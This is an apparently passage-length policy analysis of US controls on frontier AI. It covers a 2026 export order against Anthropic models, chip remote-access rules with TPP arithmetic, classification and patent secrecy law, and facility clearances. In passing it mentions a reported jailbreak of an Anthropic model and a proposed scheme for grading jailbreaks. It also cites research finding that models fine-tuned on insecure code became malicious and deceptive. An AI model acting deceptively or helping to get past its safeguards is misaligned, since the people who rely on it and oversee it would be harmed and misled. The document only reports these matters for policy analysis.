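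Section 4821 would have been a direct obstacle to the last of these claims. The court did not have to decide any of the claims, because Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once its access returned, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could avoid a ruling the same way next time, even though an order that lasts 18 days can seriously damage a business.

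Congress moved faster than the court. The four House members also asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision, whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, and what it would take to lift the order. They requested answers by 26 June. At the July hearing, Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call", a reference to reports that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. He said BIS had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. He did not describe a standard that other developers could apply to their own models. Congress can hold hearings and refuse funding, but it cannot reverse an export order without passing a law.

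### Fast, but aimed at nationality

For an official facing an emergency, the great advantage of the June order was speed. The letter, sent on a Friday evening, took two frontier models out of use within hours, whereas the reporting duty could not have removed them at all. That speed would have been valuable if a model had begun helping strangers take down power grids.

Yet the order worked as an emergency stop largely by accident. Both models went offline for everyone only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans. The order's terms would have let an American criminal in Texas keep using Fable but barred an Indian engineer at Anthropic from helping to repair its safeguards. A developer that had checked its customers' passports could have complied and still served every American, including any who meant harm. The R Street Institute adds that even then an American could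 have passed the answers on to a foreigner, and a foreigner could have hidden his location with a commercial VPN. As developers get better at verifying identity, orders of this kind will cause less disruption but also do less to contain a dangerous model.

A separate problem is that the government published no criteria. Hoefer describes two standards it might have used. It could control a model only when the model adds materially to what adversaries can already do, or it could control any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. He considers the second easier to administer because officials would not have to track every rival model. If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, the reported jailbreak did not meet the first standard. The second would also have covered GPT-5.5 and several other models, which the government did not restrict. Developers can therefore learn little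 from the June letters about how to avoid receiving one.

BIS can publish such a standard without waiting for a full rulemaking. Mayer Brown suggests using ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. BIS could use it to describe a capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, and apply the control to every developer whose model has it. This would not solve the problem of "release", but companies would know in advance whether the control applied to their models.

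Developers cannot promise that a model will never be jailbroken. Anthropic says that perfect resistance does not appear possible today, and Reddie (2026) agrees in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. If any successful jailbreak were grounds for withdrawal, every useful frontier model would be removed from sale. Anthropic has instead proposed grading jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. It is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The government could use a similar scheme to decide when a letter is justified, though it would want its own testers to do the grading.

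### OpenAI's staged release and the threat of another letter

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose identities the government knew. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do, and the government had asked it to start with a limited release. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" toward wider availability in the following weeks. It also said that the government's reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

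No published order compelled OpenAI to do this, and Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed mandatory licensing weeks earlier. But the government had just forced the best models of OpenAI's main competitor offline. Kessler made the connection openly in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary process.

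No later is-informed letter to a model developer has become public, though BIS does not normally publish such letters, and a company that received one might comply without disclosing it. To end the controls, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms are not public. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments, and Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal beforehand.

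## Limiting foreign access to computing power

The June 2026 order applied to models that Anthropic had already trained and released. Controls on chips can take effect before a model exists, because training one takes thousands of advanced chips running for weeks or months. In 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies from China and other listed countries to train advanced models on American chips, including chips they rent.

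When a company orders 10,000 chips, an export official can ask where they are going and who will use them. Rules on how AI models are used cannot apply at that stage, because no model exists yet. Chips are also easier to control than model weights, since few companies can make them and a thief cannot copy them.

BIS can use this power only against foreign actors, because an American developer that buys chips for a data centre in Texas exports nothing, however dangerous the model it plans to train. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the November rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in Virginia and train a model there. With 4E091 gone, it could probably also send the weights home without a licence, unless the recipient or end use was restricted.

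The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Those limits depended partly on how fast chips exchanged data, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections for Chinese customers. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) restricted those versions too and extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. BIS added controls on high-speed memory in December 2024 and due diligence procedures for chip factories in January 2025, the same month as the diffusion rule.

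### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second × bit length

The formula multiplies by 2 because BIS counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, as it did for training compute. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832.

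BIS calculates the "aggregate TPP" of a group of chips by adding up their individual figures. The November rule's threshold of 12 million therefore corresponds to 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 758 H100s, which would fill 95 servers of eight chips each. The National Law Review gives approximate figures for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
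| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by frontier standards. Running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, it would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is also less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the diffusion rule would have let each customer receive every year without a licence. BIS has therefore set the threshold low enough to cover smaller training runs, fine-tuning and the everyday running of models.

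### Direct sales to China

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay below the 2023 limits. Its TPP is only 2,368, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models. In April 2025, an is-informed letter from BIS required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 to China because of the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result, less than the $5.5 billion it first estimated.

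The government reversed itself within months. Nvidia announced in July that officials had assured it that they would grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. The legal basis for the payment was doubtful, since ECRA forbids charging fees for licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. BIS published no rule for either the reversal or the payment.

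BIS did publish a rule for the much stronger H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain applications to export chips to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits include the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude the B200.

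An applicant must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. For each product, the total computing power the applicant sends to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The applicant must also describe how the buyer screens its customers and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other countries.

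The more lenient policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere. A Shanghai firm may have a better chance of getting H200s at home than through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS does not explain the difference, but it may be because the new conditions were written for known sites in China.

### Controlling weights through the chips

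One of the January conditions applies to models trained in China, which American law otherwise barely covers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer weights trained on the chips without BIS's authorisation or to an end user not disclosed on the licence. The buyer and its customers must also not give military, military-intelligence or weapons users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

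Unlike 4E091, this condition has no compute threshold, so it applies to the weights of a small translation model as well as to those of a frontier model. But it covers only buyers that provide cloud services, and those buyers' customers, so a Chinese developer that bought H200s solely for its own use would not have to make the commitment about weights.

The condition also seems to forbid a cloud customer from publishing its weights online, since that would transfer them to undisclosed users. The customer could argue that published weights are outside the EAR, and BIS could answer that the promise was a condition of supplying the chips. The January rule does not resolve this. BIS would also struggle to detect a private transfer between two companies in China, and its main sanction would be to refuse the next shipment.

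### Renting chips in another country

Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. The National Law Review reports that as BIS tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips, and data centres there rented capacity to Chinese customers.

The November rule restricts the supply of covered chips and servers to data centres in any foreign country that serve companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of the 22 arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to such companies. No licence exceptions apply. BIS will review applications case by case but, according to Legal 500, has not said which factors it will consider.

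Suppose a Japanese operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local customers. The American supplier needs no licence under this rule. A year later the operator agrees to rent 700 of them to the Tokyo subsidiary of a Shanghai company, which provides about 11.1 million TPP and is still below the threshold. It then rents another 100 to a second Chinese customer, which raises the total to about 12.7 million TPP and puts it over the threshold. The operator now needs a licence, although no chip has moved and the American supplier has done nothing wrong. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the duty falls on whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original export.

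Data centres that provided this much computing power to such companies before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition these licences would lift.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share work as a single system. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. Using all 7,000 for one training run would probably link the sites, but the developer could run separate experiments or serve users at each site.

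The customer checks are probably the most demanding part of the rule. A chip supplier must find out how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether people or companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. Suppliers must also warn recipients that a later change of use may need authorisation, according to another National Law Review article on the rule.

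These checks extend to indirect customers. Holland & Knight reports that BIS counts access by a company from outside the listed countries towards the operator's threshold if that company trains models for a company inside them or provides models to one. The access of a French start-up that rents chips in Tokyo and sells a Beijing company access to its model could therefore count. This hardware control comes close to regulating access to models.

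BIS made an exception for computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Online shops and social media companies benefit most. The exception does not cover systems that generate content, but an outsider could not easily tell from a data centre's electricity use or chip count which kind of system it was running.

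BIS separately requires a licence for covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, however the data centre uses them, because it considers the risk of diversion from these countries unusually high. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The change raises the number of destinations with such a requirement from about 40 to about 45, according to Legal 500.

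### Whether BIS can regulate computing as a service

BIS describes the new control as a "logical extension" of its controls on physical shipments. Its best argument is that hardware is plainly subject to the EAR, and the control regulates that hardware based on its intended use. BIS already applies end-use checks to everything under the EAR, and it can do the same for a server that will train models for a Chinese company.

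Critics point to the cloud opinions of 2009 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that providing computing capacity is outside the Export Administration Regulations. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule considerably narrows this position but does not abandon it. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, and Congress has not passed the bill. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

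BIS has the strongest case when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve Chinese companies, because an export takes place. Its case is weaker when the Japanese operator changes customers. BIS calls this a "transfer (in-country)", which the EAR define to include a change in an item's end use within a foreign country. The definition supports BIS, but a court might still ask whether renting the same chips to a different customer changes their use or merely provides a service.

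Since October 2023 the EAR have required a licence to send covered chips anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in a listed country. BIS now maintains that this always included data centres where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half the computing power. This is BIS's weakest claim, and Morrison Foerster calls its statements about earlier deployments "contestable". A company that relied on the cloud opinions could argue that it had no fair notice of this reading. BIS advises violators to disclose what they did, but a company that does so might admit to a violation that a court would not have found.

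### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

The effect of the chip controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited access to American chips, and smuggled sales go unreported. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could fill a cluster large enough to meet the 2023 order's reporting threshold, but they were probably scattered among many buyers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case against one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

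Foreign companies can also gain computing power by renting it. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in 32 racks in Jakarta. At 2,592,000 TPP per rack, they total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the new threshold. The November rule would now require a licence for such an arrangement.

Chinese chips have not filled the gap so far. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 units of its main AI chip in 2026. Nvidia argues that the controls help Huawei by protecting it from competition in China, and Huawei's plans give that argument some support.

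Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The export controls may have caused this lag by leaving Chinese developers short of chips, but American developers also had more money. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave more direct evidence of a shortage in the same month. He said that meeting customers' demand used up most of his team's computing power, leaving little for research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less.

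The controls have probably delayed Chinese frontier training by months and made it more expensive, but they have not stopped it. Licensed sales could now supply China with more chips than smuggling does. The January rule would let BIS approve up to 500,000 H200s for China for every million that Nvidia ships to American customers. That 500,000 is more than three times the middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024.

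## Keeping AI research secret: classification, secrecy orders and their limits

Chip controls lose some of their effect whenever researchers publish a method that lets developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips. Officials might want to keep such a method secret, and the obvious tool is classification, which restricts information to people the government has cleared to see it. But officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, and private companies do most frontier AI research with their own money. Two older statutes, on patents and on nuclear weapons, apply to private work, though each covers only a small part of what AI developers know.

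### What officials can classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the general rules for classifying information. Its text, in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets four conditions. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The US government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence methods. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

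AI research could often meet the last two conditions, because the categories include technological matters relating to national security and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems. Most cases depend on whether the government owns or controls the research.

If a private laboratory discovers, at its own expense, a training method that halves the computation a frontier model needs, officials cannot classify the method, even if it would help a rival state. If the laboratory describes the method in a government survey, the government controls its copy of the response but not what the laboratory's engineers know. The order does not define "control", so an administration might claim to control any technology whose export it licenses. That reading would let every regulator classify whatever it regulates. Defense Department rules also count against it, because they generally forbid officials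 to classify a contractor's independent research unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. The government could therefore buy the method and classify it, but another laboratory that discovered it independently could still publish.

Suppose a government agency tests a private model and finds that it can break into the control systems of power stations. The agency can classify this result because it produced it, but the model remains unclassified and its developer can keep selling it. The developer's own testers could also find the same ability and publish their findings. But if some of them had already seen the agency's result, they might struggle to prove that their discovery was independent, and a cautious lawyer would advise them not to publish.

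Work under a defence contract is the easiest for the government to classify. If the Pentagon pays a company to adapt its model for military planning, using secret data, the company produces the adapted version "for" the government. Under the order, restating classified information in a new form also creates classified material, and this rule probably covers weights trained on secret documents. A contractor that makes an unexpected discovery it believes should be classified must protect it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide. The company's original commercial model stays outside the classification system.

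### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventions, but only after someone files a patent application. The patent office screens applications and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an interested agency considers that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to the office's notice in the Federal Register (2025). The office then withholds the patent and does not publish the application or forward any international application. The inventor may not disclose the invention without permission and can lose the right to a patent by doing so. An order lasts a year, and the government can renew it annually, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Comments on Updating Patent Secrecy and Export License Forms*.

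Inventors can appeal a secrecy order to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation from the agency that asked for it. They can claim once the patent office says it would otherwise have allowed the patent. If the two sides cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Inventors must prove their loss, which is difficult when they have never been free to sell the invention.

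The Federation of American Scientists (2018), which obtains its figures from the patent office, reported 5,792 secrecy orders in effect in September 2018. *Your patent sucks*, a video discussion of the 2025 statistics, gives a more recent but less well documented figure of 6,543. Most of these are old orders that agencies keep renewing. The Federation also reported that the office imposed 132 new orders in fiscal 2017, including 39 on private inventors in whose work the government had no property interest. The video gives 18 such orders for fiscal 2025. The government does not publish its current criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the orders concern AI.

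The Act does little to control frontier AI because developers can keep their best methods secret instead of applying for a patent, which would require them to explain how the invention works. Patent applications would not normally include model weights. A company that does file can still publish its method before a secrecy order arrives. Google filed for a patent on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in May 2017 and published the method the following month.

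### How secrecy orders fared in cryptography

In the 1970s academics began to publish research on codes, a field that had belonged almost entirely to the National Security Agency (NSA). In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society for engineers that presenting such papers at an international conference might break the arms export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented his group's papers anyway.

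The following April the patent office issued secrecy orders against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device, and Carl Nicolai, who had designed a voice scrambler with friends in Seattle. Both went to the press, and the university protested. The government lifted Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's within six.

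The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. A study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended in February 1981 that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent papers, and the NSA seldom asked for changes.

The episode reflects badly on secrecy orders, since the two that became public covered products for ordinary customers and were withdrawn because of the publicity. It gives only weak support to voluntary review, which lasted partly because the NSA asked for so little, and researchers who disagreed could publish anyway. The open research that worried the NSA now protects online banking and shopping, a benefit that officials reviewing each paper separately would have struggled to foresee.

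### Information that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced a similar law of 1946, covers much more private work within its narrow subject. It defines restricted data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. The definition applies no matter who produced the data, so a student who works out a bomb design alone in a library has created restricted data. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

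The Atomic Energy Act punishes anyone who communicates restricted data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. It also lets the attorney general ask a court for an injunction against a person who is about to break the law, which is more useful to an official who wants to act early.

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, consider how this applies to a model that can explain how to build a nuclear weapon. They suggest that if the developer keeps the model closed and filters its replies, only an answer that gives such an explanation might be restricted data. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the weights themselves might be restricted from the moment training encoded the information in them, because users can remove an open model's safeguards.

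If that is right, the Atomic Energy Act fills part of a gap in export control. The EAR exclude most published software, but the Act does not, and it applies to publication inside the United States as well as abroad. A court could order an American developer not to post such a model. But the power covers only nuclear information, so it would not apply to a model merely because the model helps with pathogens or cyberattacks.

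Zhang and Henderson seem too confident that there is a "high chance" of liability even when a model pieces the information together from public sources. A developer that tests its model, filters its replies and asks the government for help can plausibly say that it had no reason to expect an injury to the United States. The defence would be much weaker for a developer that published the weights after officials had warned it about a specific answer.

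Developers also cannot lawfully know most of what they are supposed to keep their models from revealing. A tester without a clearance may not be able to tell a correct bomb design from a wrong one, and a correct answer may itself be secret. Anthropic dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024) reported on the testing, and *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse* (Werner, 2025) describes the safeguards that followed, including a classifier to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic said the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in early tests. This arrangement needs no injunction, but it depends on the developer's cooperation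 and on keeping the model closed.

### The H-bomb article

The courts have tested the born-secret rule against a publisher only once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had relied on interviews and public sources. The government sued, arguing that he had put together concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

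Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, since building one would also take rare materials and a large industrial effort. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He decided that wrongly delaying the magazine's publication would do less harm than wrongly allowing it, which could lead to nuclear war.

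The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful.

The case matters for AI because it shows that a judge may block a publication he believes is extremely dangerous, even if someone else would have to do much more work to cause the harm. It also shows that blocking publication may achieve little when the information comes from public sources. Morland's competitors were a handful of hobbyists, whereas thousands of well-paid researchers in several countries are looking for better ways to train AI models.

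### What the government must show

American courts presume that a prior restraint, such as an order forbidding publication, violates the First Amendment. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court struck down an injunction against a newspaper but mentioned a few possible exceptions, such as a ban on publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

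*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats Stewart's phrase as the test for a law that classified AI research. The phrase comes from a concurring opinion that only one other justice joined, so the test is less settled than the paper implies, though Judge Warren applied it in the *Progressive* case. The paper also notes that classifying a document does not by itself stop a newspaper from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified, and the government still had to go to court to try to stop their publication.

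Suppose officials want to stop a university group from publishing a training method that halves computation. They could probably show irreparable harm, since nobody can recall a published paper. It would be much harder to prove that the harm would be direct and immediate. A hostile reader would still need chips, data, engineers and months of training, and might never build anything dangerous. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential as the bomb's had been. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives government lawyers some evidence that AI agents can cause damage, but it is much weaker evidence of what would follow from publishing a particular paper. The government would have a far stronger case against publishing step-by-step instructions for making a known pathogen more contagious.

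The government can much more easily restrict what people publish if they have agreed to keep secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review and let the government take the profits of a book he had published without that review. An AI researcher who signs a similar agreement to work on a classified project gives up much of the protection that an outside researcher has.

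### When the government pays for the research

Public funding gives officials influence over the publication of research without an injunction. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both groups. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details that would let others repeat the work.

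The board had no power to enforce this, but the journals held the papers back and flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments. Officials then had to find a way to share the missing details only with scientists who needed them for vaccines and surveillance, and they did not find a workable one. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared within about three months.

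The Dutch government had a stronger tool in export controls. It required Fouchier to get a licence before sending his manuscript to the American journal. He applied under protest and received one.

The American response led to several months of debate but settled very little. Officials could have set conditions when they awarded the grants, as President Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research advises, instead of arguing over finished papers. They could do the same for federally funded AI research, but grant conditions would not bind companies that train models with investors' money.

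### Whether AI needs its own born-secret law

Mark and Scher propose the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying sensitive AI research, though they do not claim that classification should be the government's first priority. They conclude that no existing statute allows it. Courts now expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance, so an executive order would probably not be enough. A new statute on this model would restrict certain kinds of AI research, no matter who did the work, until officials released it.

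The best argument for a secrecy law covering AI research is that methods spread more easily than chips. A rival who learns how to train a model with a tenth of the computation gains as much as one who smuggles in ten times as many chips, and customs officers cannot intercept a method. The law could also cover engineers who take one company's methods to another, which commercial secrecy agreements handle poorly.

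History offers some support. Mark and Scher recount how the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld their finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite's properties wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But Szilard's group voluntarily kept one result from one enemy for a few years. A permanent law covering a whole field would restrict researchers much more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* notes that many leading physicists accepted peacetime controls after 1945 because they had already worked in secret on the wartime bomb. Few AI researchers have worked in secret, and many built their careers on openly published papers.

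Governments could also back up nuclear secrecy by guarding materials, since someone who learns a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. The need for chips is a similar but weaker obstacle to training frontier models, and many useful experiments need only a few chips. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the internet makes enforcement harder, citing the airman Jack Teixeira, whose leaks of military secrets spread through online chat rooms in 2023.

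Congress would also have to define what must be kept secret. "Design of atomic weapons" is a fairly clear subject, but "methods that make AI more capable" could include a better way of cleaning data, faster chip software or an undergraduate's thesis. A vague definition would make cautious people stop publishing harmless work and would be hard to defend in court.

Secrecy could severely harm safety research, because a finding that reveals a danger often also shows how to reproduce it. Mark and Scher cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained language models to write insecure computer code and found that some became malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. Because the experiment was published, other researchers could repeat it and look for the cause. Under a broad born-secret law, Betley and colleagues might have been handling restricted information as soon as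 they saw the result. They would have needed permission to warn a company whose model had the same fault.

Secrecy would also weaken outside scrutiny of the laboratories and the government. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but lets them redact passages to protect national security. A federal secrecy law could lead developers to redact much more, or could override the state requirement. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already override state laws on nuclear information from AI. Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or restrain competition, but only people authorised to see the information can use its procedure for challenging a classification.

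A broad secrecy law would probably do more harm than good while capable foreign laboratories keep publishing. A narrow law is easier to justify. It could cover detailed instructions for a short list of mass-casualty weapons, including biological ones, whether a person or a model wrote them. It would need a prompt court hearing, an expiry date for each restriction and a lawful way for safety researchers to share what they find. Even then, Zhang and Henderson question whether information controls are the right tool once an AI model in an ordinary person's hands can reconstruct the secret. Governments might protect people better by guarding the physical materials for these weapons and the laboratories that handle them.

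### Secret tests for private models

The government has introduced secrecy into AI oversight without a new statute by using classified cyber benchmarks in the voluntary testing scheme of June 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA sets the threshold for coverage, and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Ordinary classification rules clearly allow the government to keep these tests secret because they are its own.

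There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. If they became public, they would end up in training data, and a model could then score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. The questions might also reveal weaknesses in real networks that the NSA knows about but nobody has fixed.

But secrecy about the threshold is harder to justify than secrecy about the test questions. A developer cannot tell in advance whether its next model will be covered, and outside researchers cannot check whether the tests measure anything useful. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order more broadly for its lack of openness, but accepts that few people would object to its cybersecurity measures alone. Mondaq points out that California, New York and Illinois define the models they regulate by computing power, so the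 same model may be covered by a published state threshold and a secret federal one. The NSA could reduce the problem by publishing the abilities it tests for and the threshold, and classifying only the questions and detailed results.

The secrecy matters much less while the scheme is voluntary than it would if BIS based an is-informed letter on a classified test result. The developer would then have to contest a finding that most of its engineers could not lawfully read, even though they would have to fix the model.

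## Imposing security on laboratories through clearances and defence contracts

An engineer needs a security clearance to read a classified test result, and the engineer's employer usually needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that a company may hold classified information. To get a facility clearance, a laboratory must accept conditions on its ownership, staff and premises, and a defence contract can add further conditions. Export controls barely affect security inside American laboratories, but officials can use these conditions to improve it if a laboratory wants government work.

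### From sponsor to inspection

Under the industrial security rules in 32 CFR part 117, a laboratory can apply for a facility clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it and shows that the laboratory needs classified information for particular work. A laboratory therefore does not qualify just because it wants better protection against spies.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most clearances for the Pentagon, then looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company fills in a form that asks, among other things, whether any foreign person owns 5 per cent or more of its shares, whether foreigners sit on its board and how much of its revenue comes from abroad. A foreign investor does not automatically disqualify the company. DCSA chooses a remedy according to how much power the investor has:

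- If the investor cannot appoint a director, a board resolution to keep it away from classified information may be enough.
- If the investor can appoint a director but does not control the company, a security control agreement adds outside directors whom the government has approved.
- If a foreign owner controls the company, a special security agreement imposes stricter limits, and the company generally needs a separate finding that giving it Top Secret information serves the national interest.
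- Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the foreign owner hands its votes to cleared American citizens and keeps little more than the right to profits.

DCSA also vets the people who run the company. The senior manager, the facility security officer and the official in charge of the insider-threat programme must hold clearances at the facility's level. The board can formally exclude other directors and executives from classified information instead of having them cleared. Companies may have only as many cleared employees as the work requires, so a laboratory could not use the system to vet its whole staff.

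If the company's engineers will use classified systems only at government sites, it doesn't need its own vault. If the company will keep classified material itself, it needs approved safes or alarmed rooms, and DCSA must authorise each computer system that processes the material. In either case, the company must report security breaches, suspicious approaches to its staff and changes in ownership.

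The company inspects itself at least once a year, and DCSA carries out its own reviews. If DCSA finds serious problems, it can invalidate the clearance, which blocks new classified work, or revoke it.

### What Anthropic's clearance protected

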